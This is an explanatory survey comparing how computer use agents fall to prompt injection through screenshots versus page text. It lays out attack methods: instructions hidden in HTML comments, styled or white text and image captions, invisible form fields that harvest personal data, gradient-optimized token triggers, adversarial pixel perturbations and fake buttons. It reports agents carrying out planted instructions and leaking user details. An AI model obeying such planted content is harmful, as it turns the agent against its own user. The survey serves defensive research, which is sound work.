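# Security of vision compared with language in computer use agents

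## How a computer use agent reads a screen

A computer use agent is an AI model that operates a computer through the windows, menus and buttons designed for people. The user gives it a task in ordinary language, such as booking a table or filling in an expense form. The agent reads the screen, sends a click or some keystrokes, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes or gives up. A browser agent does the same, but only inside a web browser. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offered this ability to outside developers in October 2024. The developer Simon Willison pointed out then that earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not give coordinates on a screenshot, so they had no reliable way to direct a mouse. OpenAI and Google have since released computer use agents too.

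Strangers write much of what appears on a computer use agent's screen. Advertisements, product reviews, emails and shared documents all pass into the model that chooses the next click, and any of them can contain an attempt to mislead it. The text channel delivers this content as text, such as the source code of a web page, while the image channel delivers it as pixels. Researchers disagree about whether the image channel is easier to attack, and the comparison depends on what each channel carries.

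### The loop

Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, describe the agent's work in the standard notation for intelligent agents. At step *t* the computer is in a state *s*ₜ, which includes every running process and every window. The agent never receives that state. It receives an observation *o*ₜ, such as a picture of the foreground window, and combines it with the user's instruction *i* to choose an action *a*ₜ:

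*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *o*ₜ, *i*)

The policy π is the rule that links observations to actions. In current agents, it is a large model and its prompt. The sign ~ means that the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same screen can lead to different clicks on different runs. Working agents also keep a record of earlier observations and actions. An agent can judge a page only by the part of *s*ₜ that *o*ₜ contains, and most of the attacks in this field exploit the difference between the two.

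A program around the model, often called a harness, implements the formula. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who build on Claude, describes a loop that begins when the harness captures the screen and sends the image to the model along with the task. The model receives an image but replies in text, perhaps with a short comment and then a structured request that names an action and its parameters, such as a left click at pixel (512, 742), counted from the top left corner. A parser in the harness translates the request into a mouse or keyboard event, which the harness carries out on a real or virtual machine. The harness then returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting an action or reaches a step limit.

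In Google's *Computer use* for Gemini models, the parser is part of the developer's code. It scales the model's coordinates to the size of the actual window and halts if a rule blocks the action. Grounding is the step that turns an intention ("press the submit button") into a specific element or point on the screen. Older agents often handled grounding in a separate component, while current models usually return the coordinates themselves.

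A page can change between the observation and the click. Claude may return several actions in one turn, all planned from a single screenshot, and the harness runs them in order until one fails. OpenAI's guide to computer use includes a sample program that rechecks the position of the permitted control just before clicking, because the page may have moved. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends a different arrangement, in which the model writes short programs that operate the mouse or the browser. A program can contain loops and conditions, so the agent may take many actions before it looks at the screen again.

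### What the observation contains

The most complete text version of a web page is its HTML source or the DOM, the tree of elements that the browser builds from that source and that scripts then change. Crawlers, summarizing systems and some browser agents commonly work from the HTML or the plain text inside it. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents installed as browser extensions can read the DOM directly, but that an agent that has only the DOM may misread a page whose content is in pictures or advertisements.

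Browsers also produce a shorter description of the page, called the accessibility tree, for screen readers and similar aids. Cloudflare (2026), which rents out hosted browsers, describes it as a structured view of the rendered page that gives each element's role, name, state, value and place in the hierarchy. Playwright, a browser automation library, offers agents a tool that works from this tree alone. The tool gives each element a short reference, and the model identifies an element by its reference instead of by its position, as a screenshot agent would.

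Phones have a counterpart called the UI tree, which matches the display less closely. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Android version includes hidden and off-screen elements but omits some of what the user can see. In the paper's 300 trials of everyday phone tasks, adding a screenshot to the tree raised success only marginally. Those trials used GPT-4o and o4-mini, which much stronger models have since replaced.

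Agents that work across a whole desktop mostly use screenshots, since no single text description covers every program on the machine. Anthropic's computer use tool works only through screenshots and coordinates, and OpenAI's and Google's tools for GPT and Gemini models have a similar screenshot loop. In one variant, software finds the clickable elements and draws a numbered box around each, and the model chooses one by its number. WebVoyager, a research browser agent from 2024, worked this way. The numbered boxes helped models that could not yet give coordinates, and they are less needed now that models can.

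Browser agents now commonly read both text and screenshots. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives Claude screenshots and the accessibility tree. Anthropic advises developers to have the model read the tree first, because that often costs less than an image and because an element reference still works after a layout shift that would make a pixel coordinate wrong. The model falls back on screenshots for content that the tree does not describe, such as canvas drawings, embedded video and remote desktops. Sager and colleagues surveyed 87 agents from 2024 or earlier, saw the field moving from text to images, and recommended that it continue. Vendors' 2026 browser tools have partly moved back toward text, so agents that rely on screenshots alone are now mainly desktop agents. Shapira and colleagues observe that a hybrid agent is more flexible but also gives an attacker more than one way in.

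### From pixels to model input

A screenshot goes through several changes before a language model can use it, starting with resizing. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude divides an image into squares of 28 by 28 pixels, called patches, and each patch counts as one visual token. Models on the standard tier accept at most 1,568 visual tokens, so a 1920 by 1080 screenshot shrinks to 1456 by 819. With a little padding at the bottom, the resized image is 52 patches wide and 30 patches high, or 1,560 tokens. Models on the high-resolution tier accept up to 4,784 tokens and take the same screenshot at full size.

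Resizing a screenshot removes detail and can make small text disappear, whether it comes from an attacker or a legitimate source such as a bank. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 by 2160 display, which becomes about 5 pixels wide at 1280 by 720. In OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* for GPT-5.6, a 6000 by 6000 image makes 35,344 patches at its original size and 2,500 after resizing. OpenAI advises against using this resizing setting when a task needs precise coordinates. Claude can zoom in on part of the screen at full resolution, but something has to prompt it to check that part first.

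Published designs of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, share the next two stages. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the patches around it. A projection layer then converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words, and they are placed beside the text in the input sequence. Some designs first compress hundreds of patch vectors into a fixed number, such as 64, which loses more detail.

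A tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, each with one stored vector. An attacker who writes text can choose the pieces and their order, but can't create a piece partway between two others. Pixel values are nearly continuous. A 28 by 28 patch in three colours holds 2,352 values, each from 0 to 255, and changing a few of them slightly moves the resulting vector slightly. Anyone who has the model's weights can calculate which changes move its output in a chosen direction.

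Discrete text is also much easier to search than images. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues used string matching to look for 3,963 suspicious phrases across 1.2 billion web addresses, then checked the hits by hand. Their method could not find a phrase that appeared only in an image.

### Planted instructions and how studies count them

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in content the agent reads while working for its user. It is called a visual prompt injection if it reaches the model through an image or a screenshot. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Khodayari and colleagues explain that injections work because applications put the developer's instructions and other people's data into one context, with no reliable way to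 separate them. Screenshots don't separate them either, because their tokens join the same sequence.

Every study of such attacks assumes a threat model, a statement of what the attacker controls and knows. Shapira and colleagues assume a weak attacker, who can post a comment, buy an advertisement or edit a shared document but cannot observe the agent's reasoning. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) considers two attackers: a content provider, such as a seller who uploads product photographs, and a website owner, who controls the entire rendered page. Both can refine an attack by trying it on publicly available agents. Threat models also differ in whether the attacker has the model's weights and gradients (white-box) or not (black-box). A black-box attacker may build an attack on one model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on another.

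Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 planted instructions in the Common Crawl web archive. They traced 80.6 percent to the site's own operator, 17.6 percent to people who supplied material such as job postings, and 1.8 percent to comments and similar posts. These figures are weak evidence of who would attack an agent's user, because many operators were trying to keep crawlers off their content or to detect bots.

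The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. Du and colleagues write the condition for a screenshot agent as

π(*p*, *h*ₜ, *x*ₜ′) ∈ 𝒜_mal

where *p* is the prompt, *h*ₜ the history, *x*ₜ′ the altered screenshot and 𝒜_mal the set of actions that depart from what the user asked for. What goes into that set is up to each study, and the choice can swamp every other difference. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 injections from real pages and asked 13 models, among them members of the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and GPT families, to summarize the pages as plain text. The models followed the injection in 3.9 percent of runs. Shapira and colleagues report 80 to 100 percent against browser agents of 2025, including OpenAI's Operator and the open-source Browser Use, whose underlying models stronger ones have since overtaken. They wrote their own injections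 to look like helpful guidance for the task in hand, and they tested agents that could act. The two figures measure such different things that neither contradicts the other. Some studies report several stages of success in place of a single rate, because an agent can adopt the attacker's goal and then fail to carry it out.

### Three ways to mislead an agent through the screen

In the simplest visual attack, the attacker puts an instruction on the screen, in a notice, a pop-up window or a picture, using words that both people and the model can read. The attacker needs no mathematics and no access to the model. This is the visual attack most like an ordinary text injection, so it is the natural case for comparing vision with language.

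An adversarial perturbation is a set of small, wordless changes to an image's pixel values. The attacker uses optimization to find changes that shift the model's output towards a chosen action, and a person looking at the picture may not notice them. The method depends on pixel values being nearly continuous. The attacker needs either the model's gradients or a substitute model and some luck that the perturbation transfers to the target. The changes must also survive any resizing by the harness.

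In a grounding error, the agent keeps the user's goal but clicks the wrong control. This can happen without an attacker. Anthropic lists visually similar elements nearby as a common reason for Claude to choose the wrong one. An attacker can cause the same error on purpose by placing a false button beside the real one or by moving an element after the screenshot is taken. These attacks can work without any text addressed to the model, so a filter that looks for instructions would not detect them. Agents that read an accessibility tree face a version of this problem too, because the page's author also writes the button names that appear in the tree.

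The categories overlap at the edges. A button with a false label is a deceptive control and a piece of readable text at once.

### One page, five hiding places

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a desk lamp, and the product page contains five sentences that someone wrote to divert the agent. The first is in an HTML comment, a note in the source code that browsers never display. The second is in a paragraph that the page's styling removes from display. The third is ordinary text in white on a white background. The fourth is a caption printed in the product photograph. The fifth is a plain notice above the "Buy" button.

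| Where the sentence is | Agent that reads the HTML | Agent that reads the accessibility tree | Agent that sees only the screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Reaches it | Does not | Does not |
| Text hidden by styling | Reaches it | Normally does not | Does not |
| White text on white | Reaches it | Usually reaches it | Does not |
| Caption inside the picture | Does not, unless the page repeats it as alternative text | Same as for HTML | Reaches it, if still legible after resizing |
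| Visible notice | Reaches it | Reaches it | Reaches it |

The HTML reader reads four of the five sentences, and the screenshot agent reads two. An agent that uses both sources in full reads all five. Vendors can reduce that number by filtering the page text the agent receives. The page-reading functions in Anthropic's browser tool return only visible elements and visible text by default. White text on a white background is hard for such a filter to catch, because the browser does draw the letters.

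If attackers kept behaving as they do now, the screenshot agent would miss most of the injections they plant. About 70 percent of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were in places that browsers never render, such as comments, metadata and the headers sent with a page. Overall, 87 percent were invisible to people. But some of that 87 percent would still appear in a screenshot, because the study classed text as hidden when its contrast with the background fell below 4.5 to 1, a common accessibility minimum, and pale grey letters well under that line can still be legible. Du and colleagues recover such faint text by inverting the near-white parts of a screenshot before reading it. Text leaves no trace in the pixels only when its colour exactly matches the background. Khodayari and colleagues also counted text outside the visible part of the page as hidden, though an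 agent may reach it by scrolling. Their search covered only text, so it doesn't show how many captions of the fourth kind exist.

A model may receive an instruction planted in a page without following it. HTML can help the model resist, because the markup around a sentence can reveal that the page hides it. In Khodayari and colleagues' test, compliance fell from 3.9 percent with plain text to 1.1 percent with HTML. Part of this drop came from errors, which ended one in five HTML runs, mostly because the page was too long for the model. Compliance was also 1.1 percent with the accessibility snapshot, which had few errors, but in some of those runs the instruction may not have reached the model.

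Each channel also carries evidence that would help an agent check a page. HTML contains the address behind a link, which a screenshot usually leaves out. A screenshot shows which of two overlapping buttons is on top, which an agent with only the source would have to work out from the styling rules. A user watching the agent shop for the lamp sees only the screen, so they can spot the notice and the caption but not the other three sentences.

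## What the text-focused security work established

Most of what researchers know about planted instructions comes from studies of agents that read web pages, emails and files as text. This work began in early 2023, before developers could buy access to a computer use agent. It supplied many of the attacks, scoring rules and defences that later studies of screenshot agents build on.

### From chat assistants to tool-using agents

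Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chatbot. In Greshake and colleagues' tests, the attacker instead controlled a web page, a message or a stored note. They tested Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser, and small applications they built on OpenAI models with mock search, email and memory tools. In the Bing tests, the attacker's instruction was in an HTML comment.

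The paper demonstrates attacks but does not report how often they succeed. In one session, Bing Chat persuaded a user to give a name and then offered a link that contained it. The planted text stated only the goal, and the model generated the persuasive messages itself. A mock email assistant forwarded a malicious message to the user's contacts, and an instruction saved in memory took effect again in a later session. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but it accepted similar text from a web page. The attack was weaker against the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and lost much of its effect in larger projects. Greshake and colleagues also hid a prompt in an image as an example, because they expected models that accept images to provide another route for attack.

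Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, measured how often such attacks work on agents that call software tools. The attacker controls one field of a record that a tool returns, such as the body of a doctor's review, but not the reviewer's name or star rating. The agent receives the record as text. The benchmark pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases. Each case begins just after the agent has fetched the record. An attack meant to cause direct harm succeeds if the agent then calls the harmful tool. An attack meant to steal data succeeds only if the agent both retrieves the private data and sends it out.

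GPT-4, prompted to reason and then act, followed the attacker's instruction in 24 percent of cases, and in 47 percent when an emphatic preamble came before it. A GPT-4 version fine-tuned for tool calls did so in about 7 percent of cases with or without the preamble. The preamble lowered Claude 2's rate from 11 to 3 percent, perhaps because blunt wording makes an attack easier to recognize. All these models are several generations old.

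In *InjecAgent*, the agent takes only a step or two. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on whole tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking accounts. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, with the attacker's text in emails, files and web pages that the agent reads through tools. A program then checks the accounts to see whether, for instance, money has moved. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

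The most detailed results are for GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. When a generic note told GPT-4o to do another task first, and addressed the model and the user by their correct names, the attack succeeded in 47.7 percent of cases. Calling GPT-4o by another model's name cut the rate to 23.7 percent. Attacks succeeded in 92 percent of cases on the Slack tasks, where the attacker wrote a large share of what the tools returned, but never for a travel goal that required two unrelated actions. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weak ones often failed at the attacker's task too. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that an agent is incapable rather than secure, which complicates any comparison with agents that misread screens.

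### Attacks through web pages

In *WIPI*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker control of the whole page. They cloned four real web pages and added instructions styled to be invisible to human readers. Agents visiting the pages fetched the source and passed its text, including the hidden instructions, to the model. On average, the agents carried out the planted instruction in 94 percent of attempts for ChatGPT with seven browsing plugins, 91 percent for eight custom versions of ChatGPT built for web search, and 100 percent for agents on three open models, including Mixtral 8x7B. All of these systems are long out of date.

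The main tests gave ChatGPT only a web address, with no user request that could conflict with the planted instruction. But the attacks still succeeded more than 85 percent of the time when the user also asked for something, such as a summary. A more serious limitation is that half the planted instructions were harmless, such as a request to act as a translator. With the plugins, the lowest success rate was 63 percent, for instructions that sent ChatGPT to another website. Text agents can also miss part of a page. In a preliminary test, a plugin cut long pages short, so some planted text never reached the model.

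Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *EIA*, chose a target that uses both channels. SeeAct, a research browser agent, works in two steps. If *i* is the screenshot, *h* the HTML, *T* the user's task and *A* the list of earlier actions, then

*d* = π₁(*i*, *T*, *A*)

*a* = π₂(*i*, *h*, *d*, *T*, *A*)

In the first step, the model looks at the screenshot and writes a description *d* of the next action. In the second, it also uses the HTML to turn *d* into an action *a* on a specific element. The attacker controls some of the site's code, either as a dishonest developer or through a compromised software library, and adds an invisible form field that imitates a real one. The screenshot and the description stay the same, and only the second step goes wrong.

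Liao and colleagues tested 177 steps from tasks on real websites in which the agent has to enter personal details. An attack succeeded if the agent chose the false field and typed the right detail into it. Against an agent using GPT-4V, the best version of the attack succeeded in 70 percent of steps. Agents built on two open Llava models leaked less, at most 49 and 16 percent, but they also completed fewer of the same steps without an attack. Current models are far stronger than all three. The false field disappeared after receiving the data and the agent continued its task, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

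Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, attacked an agent that reads the accessibility tree. Their attacker controls a stretch of HTML, such as a comment or an advertisement, and has the weights of the model, Llama 3.1 8B. Instead of writing a sentence, the attacker computes a trigger, a string of tokens that need not mean anything to a reader. The search looks for the trigger *x* that minimizes

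−Σₖ log *p*(*y* | *b*ₖ ‖ *x* ‖ *c*ₖ)

where *y* is the action the attacker wants, *b*ₖ and *c*ₖ are the text before and after the trigger in the *k*th example prompt, and ‖ joins strings together. A low value means that the model is likely to output *y* whatever the user has asked for. This is the closest textual relative of an adversarial perturbation. Because tokens are discrete, the algorithm uses gradients only to pick out promising replacements for individual tokens, then tries them and keeps the best.

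Johnson and colleagues computed one trigger for each of five websites and tested each on 200 user requests. The agent took the attacker's action at least 83 percent of the time on every site. Another trigger, computed on eight login pages, extracted a username, a password or both on six of eleven new pages. The website triggers failed completely on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Computing the triggers required the weights of a small open model, so without transfer to other models they are weak evidence about commercial agents.

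### How the text defences work

The simplest defences change the text around the untrusted content. In one, the harness puts special markers, called delimiters, around whatever a tool returns and tells the model to ignore instructions between them. Spotlighting is a well-known version. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool's output, so that the attacker's text doesn't come last. Debenedetti and colleagues found that several of the defences they tested even improved GPT-4o's performance on ordinary tasks, presumably because they kept the model focused on the original request.

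Other defences train the model itself. StruQ uses structured queries, which put instructions and data in separate slots in the input, and trains the model to obey only what is in the instruction slot. An instruction hierarchy extends this to several ranks: the developer's messages outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything a tool returns. Liao and colleagues object that web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as labels explaining what to type in a field. A browser agent needs to follow some of them to fill in a form.

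A text classifier is usually a small language model, trained on examples of attacks and ordinary text, that reads each tool output before the agent does. If it detects an injection, the harness removes the text or stops the run. In the *AgentDojo* tests, the classifier raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful. A classifier also has to recognize an attack from its wording, which is hard when the planted sentence resembles ordinary guidance on a form.

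The remaining family of defenses leaves the text alone and separates data from control outside the model by limiting what the agent can do. In the simplest version, the agent picks the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted content and can use no others. An agent asked to summarize emails then has no way to send one. This cut attack success on GPT-4o to 7.5 percent. It fails when the agent can't plan its tools in advance, or when the tools for the task are also enough for the attack, as in 17 percent of the benchmark's cases. Some more elaborate designs have one model plan the work while isolated models handle the untrusted data. Others track where each piece of data came from and use that to block data from reaching sensitive actions. Even with these designs, a hotel listing could persuade the agent to recommend that hotel, because the recommendation requires no forbidden action.

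### Attackers who adapt

Most of these defences looked strong when their designers tested them against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, using attackers who could adapt. Such an attacker submits a text, sees how the defended system responds, and revises the best attempts. Nasr and colleagues automated this loop with reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

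| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on separate slots for instructions and data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Text classifiers | Above 90% |
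| PIGuard | Text classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text derails a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. The rows can't be used to rank the defenses, because the benchmarks and models differ. Model Armor protected Gemini 2.5 Pro and MELON protected Llama 3.3 70B, and newer models have since overtaken both. The attackers also had many attempts and, against the classifiers, could see the detector's confidence score, so they got much more feedback than someone who posts a single product review.

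On a set of cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent and the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues note that research on image classifiers had found the opposite: gradient methods needed little compute and broke defences far more reliably than people could. Text attackers have done well without gradient methods, which Nasr and colleagues still consider unreliable for text, partly because a small change in wording can shift the model's behaviour unpredictably.

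*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker with less information, which learns only whether an injection succeeded and doesn't know which defence is running. This adaptive attacker still raised the success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28 percent on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. Five defences had held the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, but only Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls, also did so against the adaptive attacker. Attacks worked much more often when the user left the choice of action to the content, for example by asking the agent to do whatever a message says, which gives the agent no specific instructions from the user to follow.

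None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke is of the same kind as Progent, which enforces rules outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when Progent's developers tested it with their own adaptive attacks, roughly 0.5 to 4.2 percent succeeded. The attacks targeted the language model that updates Progent's rules, the only part of the system that an attacker might persuade. The evidence so far favours controls outside the model, though only a few groups have tried hard to break them.

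The models have improved as well. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Fewer than 1 percent of the attacks reused from Gray Swan's public red-teaming contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers then built a stronger attacker from teams of AI agents that try out injections, share notes and study each other's best attempts.

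They tested it on 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as an entry in a health log during a task about booking a tutor. An attack counted as a success only if the agent called that exact tool with almost exactly the right values. The attacker reliably succeeded even against models that had looked robust in earlier tests, and stronger attacking models succeeded more often. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash showed little resistance. The attacks were easier because Google switched off the protections that surround Gemini in its products, and because a harmless goal gives a model less reason to refuse than a theft would. The result still shows that models from 2026 can treat an instruction in a tool's output as if it came from the user.

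### What reaches an agent that sees only the screen

In nearly all of this research, the model receives the untrusted content as a string of text. Several of the defences depend on having that string, so that a harness can put markers around it or a classifier can read it. A screenshot contains no such string, so whether the same defences can protect images is a separate question.

Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) argue in *VPI-Bench* that attacks through HTML, the DOM or manipulated text are ineffective against agents that work from rendered screenshots, such as Anthropic's. They include *EIA* and *AgentDojo* among these attacks.

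*EIA* comes close to a direct test. Besides individual details, Liao and colleagues tried to steal the user's entire request, which can reveal a whole travel plan. This requires misleading SeeAct's first step, which reads only the screenshot and decides what the agent will type. The attack never succeeded with invisible text, but when Liao and colleagues made the text faintly visible, the GPT-4V agent typed out the full request in up to 16 percent of steps. The two Llava agents never did, probably because they were worse at reading and following text in images. Hidden HTML therefore did not affect the vision-only step, as Cao and colleagues would predict, but visible text from the same HTML did. Comparing the 16 percent with the earlier 70 percent doesn't show which channel is more vulnerable, because the attacker had different goals in the two tests.

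The claim is too broad for visible text. Shapira and colleagues say a sentence planted in a comment or review works against agents that read the DOM, screenshots or both. Cao and colleagues rely on this in their benchmark, where each planted instruction appears on the screen and in the HTML so it can reach both kinds of agent. The injections in *AgentDojo* are mostly plain sentences in emails, files and web pages. If a computer use agent opened one of those emails in an ordinary mail program, the sentence would be in the screenshot. Debenedetti and colleagues left agents that process images to future work, so their results don't show how often such an agent would follow the injected instructions.

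The usual labels obscure this overlap. *LoginTrap* (2026), a study of phishing attacks on browser agents, divides earlier attacks into two groups. The textual or structural group includes attacks in ordinary page text, and the visual group includes pop-ups and banners. An agent that works from screenshots can encounter attacks from both groups.

The computed triggers of Johnson and colleagues depend on an exact sequence of tokens, and a screenshot would turn the same characters into image patches. Such a trigger would probably lose its effect on an agent that only looks at the screen, even if the page showed it in large print, but the agent could still read a plainly worded instruction.

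## Three views of how vision compares with text

Security researchers disagree about how vision compares with text as a weakness in computer use agents. Some see vision as a separate weakness that research on text attacks has left mostly unexamined. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Render Before Reading* that a planted instruction is more dangerous as text than as a picture of the same text. Others, mostly designers of defences, think that ranking vision against text distracts from what a misled agent can do.

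### Vision as a neglected weakness

This case comes mainly from people who build attacks on screenshot agents, including Cao and colleagues, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, and Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*. Put together with related work, their argument runs as follows:

1. The screenshot decides what a click means. A click at a given pair of coordinates might open a menu or delete a file, depending on what is there. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, therefore call perception the "trust anchor" of a computer use agent. An access rule can't judge the coordinates without the picture.
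2. An attacker can adjust pixels almost continuously. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, called visual input a "weak link" for this reason. By their count, a small picture that takes up 32 tokens in the model MiniGPT-4 has about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible versions. Thirty-two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow only 10¹²⁸ combinations.
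3. People may not notice the change, and a text filter has nothing to read. Aichberger and colleagues contrast this with text attacks, which they say need direct access to the agent's text input and which filters catch increasingly well.
4. Safety training is mostly textual, so a model that refuses a harmful request in words may accept it in a picture. This premise comes from research on jailbreaks.

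They conclude that vision gives attackers a route that text-based tests don't cover and text-based defences don't guard.

The argument supports the claim that vision is a separate weakness better than the claim that vision is weaker than text. An attacker still needs the model's weights or a close substitute to find an image that works, so the number of possible images does not by itself make an attack easy. Liu, Sun and colleagues trained each of their image patches on the same model they then attacked. The contrast with text is also hard to accept, because anyone who posts a review can already put text in front of an agent, and Nasr and colleagues later got past every text filter they tested in most cases.

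The point about people also doesn't apply to every visual attack. Cao and colleagues concede that a person would usually spot their readable injections, but they assume the user has handed over the task and isn't watching.

### Text as the stronger channel for injection

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Leiden University, also start from the fact that training is mostly textual. They draw a different conclusion from it:

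1. A model first learns to continue text. It picks up the habit of following instructions afterwards, almost entirely from written instructions paired with suitable responses.
2. Images enter training mainly as material to describe or answer questions about.
3. A model should therefore be strongly inclined to act on a written command, and much less inclined to act on the same command in a picture, even if it can read every word.
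4. An injection works only if the model treats the planted words as a command.

The same injection should therefore work better as text than as an image. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues propose a defence based on this difference, which turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it.

They see no conflict with the research on jailbreaks, because refusing harmful content and following an instruction are separate behaviours, and both are weaker for images. This makes jailbreaks easier, since the model is less likely to refuse, but injections harder, since it is less likely to follow the planted instruction. If that instruction is openly harmful, such as sending out the user's passwords, both effects apply, and the argument alone doesn't show which is larger.

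The argument from Zhang, Baroian and colleagues also covers only attacks written in words. Their threat model excludes image-based attacks, such as false buttons and adversarial perturbations, which contain no readable command. They say their defence does not help when the untrusted content is already an image, as a screenshot is. They also expect the gap between vision and text to shrink in models trained to operate graphical interfaces, because that training teaches a model to act on what appears on screen. Their argument is therefore weakest for the agents that depend most on screenshots.

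Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, accept that there is a gap on average but argue that the average leaves out too much. The gap may differ between a command to add a line, which leaves the model's answer to the user intact, and a command to replace the answer, which has to override the user's request. They also point out that when an image attack fails, the model may not have read the words, or it may have read them and followed the user anyway. Sharper vision would remove any protection in the first case but not in the second.

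### The combination and the agent's authority

A third group of researchers objects to the contest itself. Their argument has these premises:

1. An agent chooses each action from all its inputs together, so an attack in one channel can strengthen an attack in another.
2. A defence that checks one channel can miss what another contains.
3. Nobody knows how to train a model that reliably resists planted content in either channel.
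4. The damage depends on what the agent has the authority to do.

On this view, developers should protect the agent as a whole and limit what it may do after reading untrusted content, however that content arrives.

Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, make the case for interaction between channels. They write the agent's action as

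*a* = *A*(*S*, *I*, *E*, *C*)

where *S* is the developer's system prompt, *I* an image, *E* outside material such as a web page, and *C* the user's command. An experiment that alters only the image or only the web page can't detect an effect that needs both. Their own attack, CrossInject, alters three of the four inputs:

*a*′ = *A*(*S*, *I* + *δ*, *E*′, *C*′)

The outside material *E*′ contains the planted instruction, and the perturbation *δ*, added to the image, reinforces it. A model represents words and pictures in different regions of its internal space, so it is hard to make an image match a sentence directly. The attacker instead has an image generator draw a scene that illustrates the planted task, then computes *δ* so that the original image resembles that scene to a vision encoder. The attacker also adds a computed string to the user's command *C*′, which makes the model more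 likely to comply.

In one set of tests, leaving out the image perturbation lowered the attack's success rate by 6 to 28 percentage points. An earlier attack that relied on the image alone never succeeded in the paper's experiments. An image can therefore strengthen a text attack even when an image attack fails alone. But the attacks targeted recipe and poetry assistants, which did not operate computers and ran on two older models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision. An attacker who can edit the user's command also has far more control than someone who plants an indirect prompt injection.

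Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built web pop-ups that display a routine request, such as to sign in again, while the address behind the button appears only in the HTML, so a guard that inspects only the screenshot cannot check where the button leads. With some agents, it is hard to assign an attack to one channel. The agent in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), for example, can look at a screenshot and then act through the accessibility tree, with the output of its own code in the same context. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, warn that defending one channel alone leaves the whole system exposed, though by channels they mean web content and the interface to outside tools.

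The premises about training and authority come from people who design defences. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that adversarial images remain an open problem after more than a decade of research, and recommends building systems that stay secure even when the model is fooled. Chaikin and Sahib, of the browser company Brave, reached a similar position in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* after attacking one AI browser through a screenshot and another through ordinary page text. They traced both attacks to browsers that let the assistant take powerful actions without separating the user's request from web content. Meta's "Rule of Two", described in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), responds to that fault by limiting authority. Under the rule, an agent should not have untrusted input, whether text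 or pictures, at the same time as both sensitive data and outside communication.

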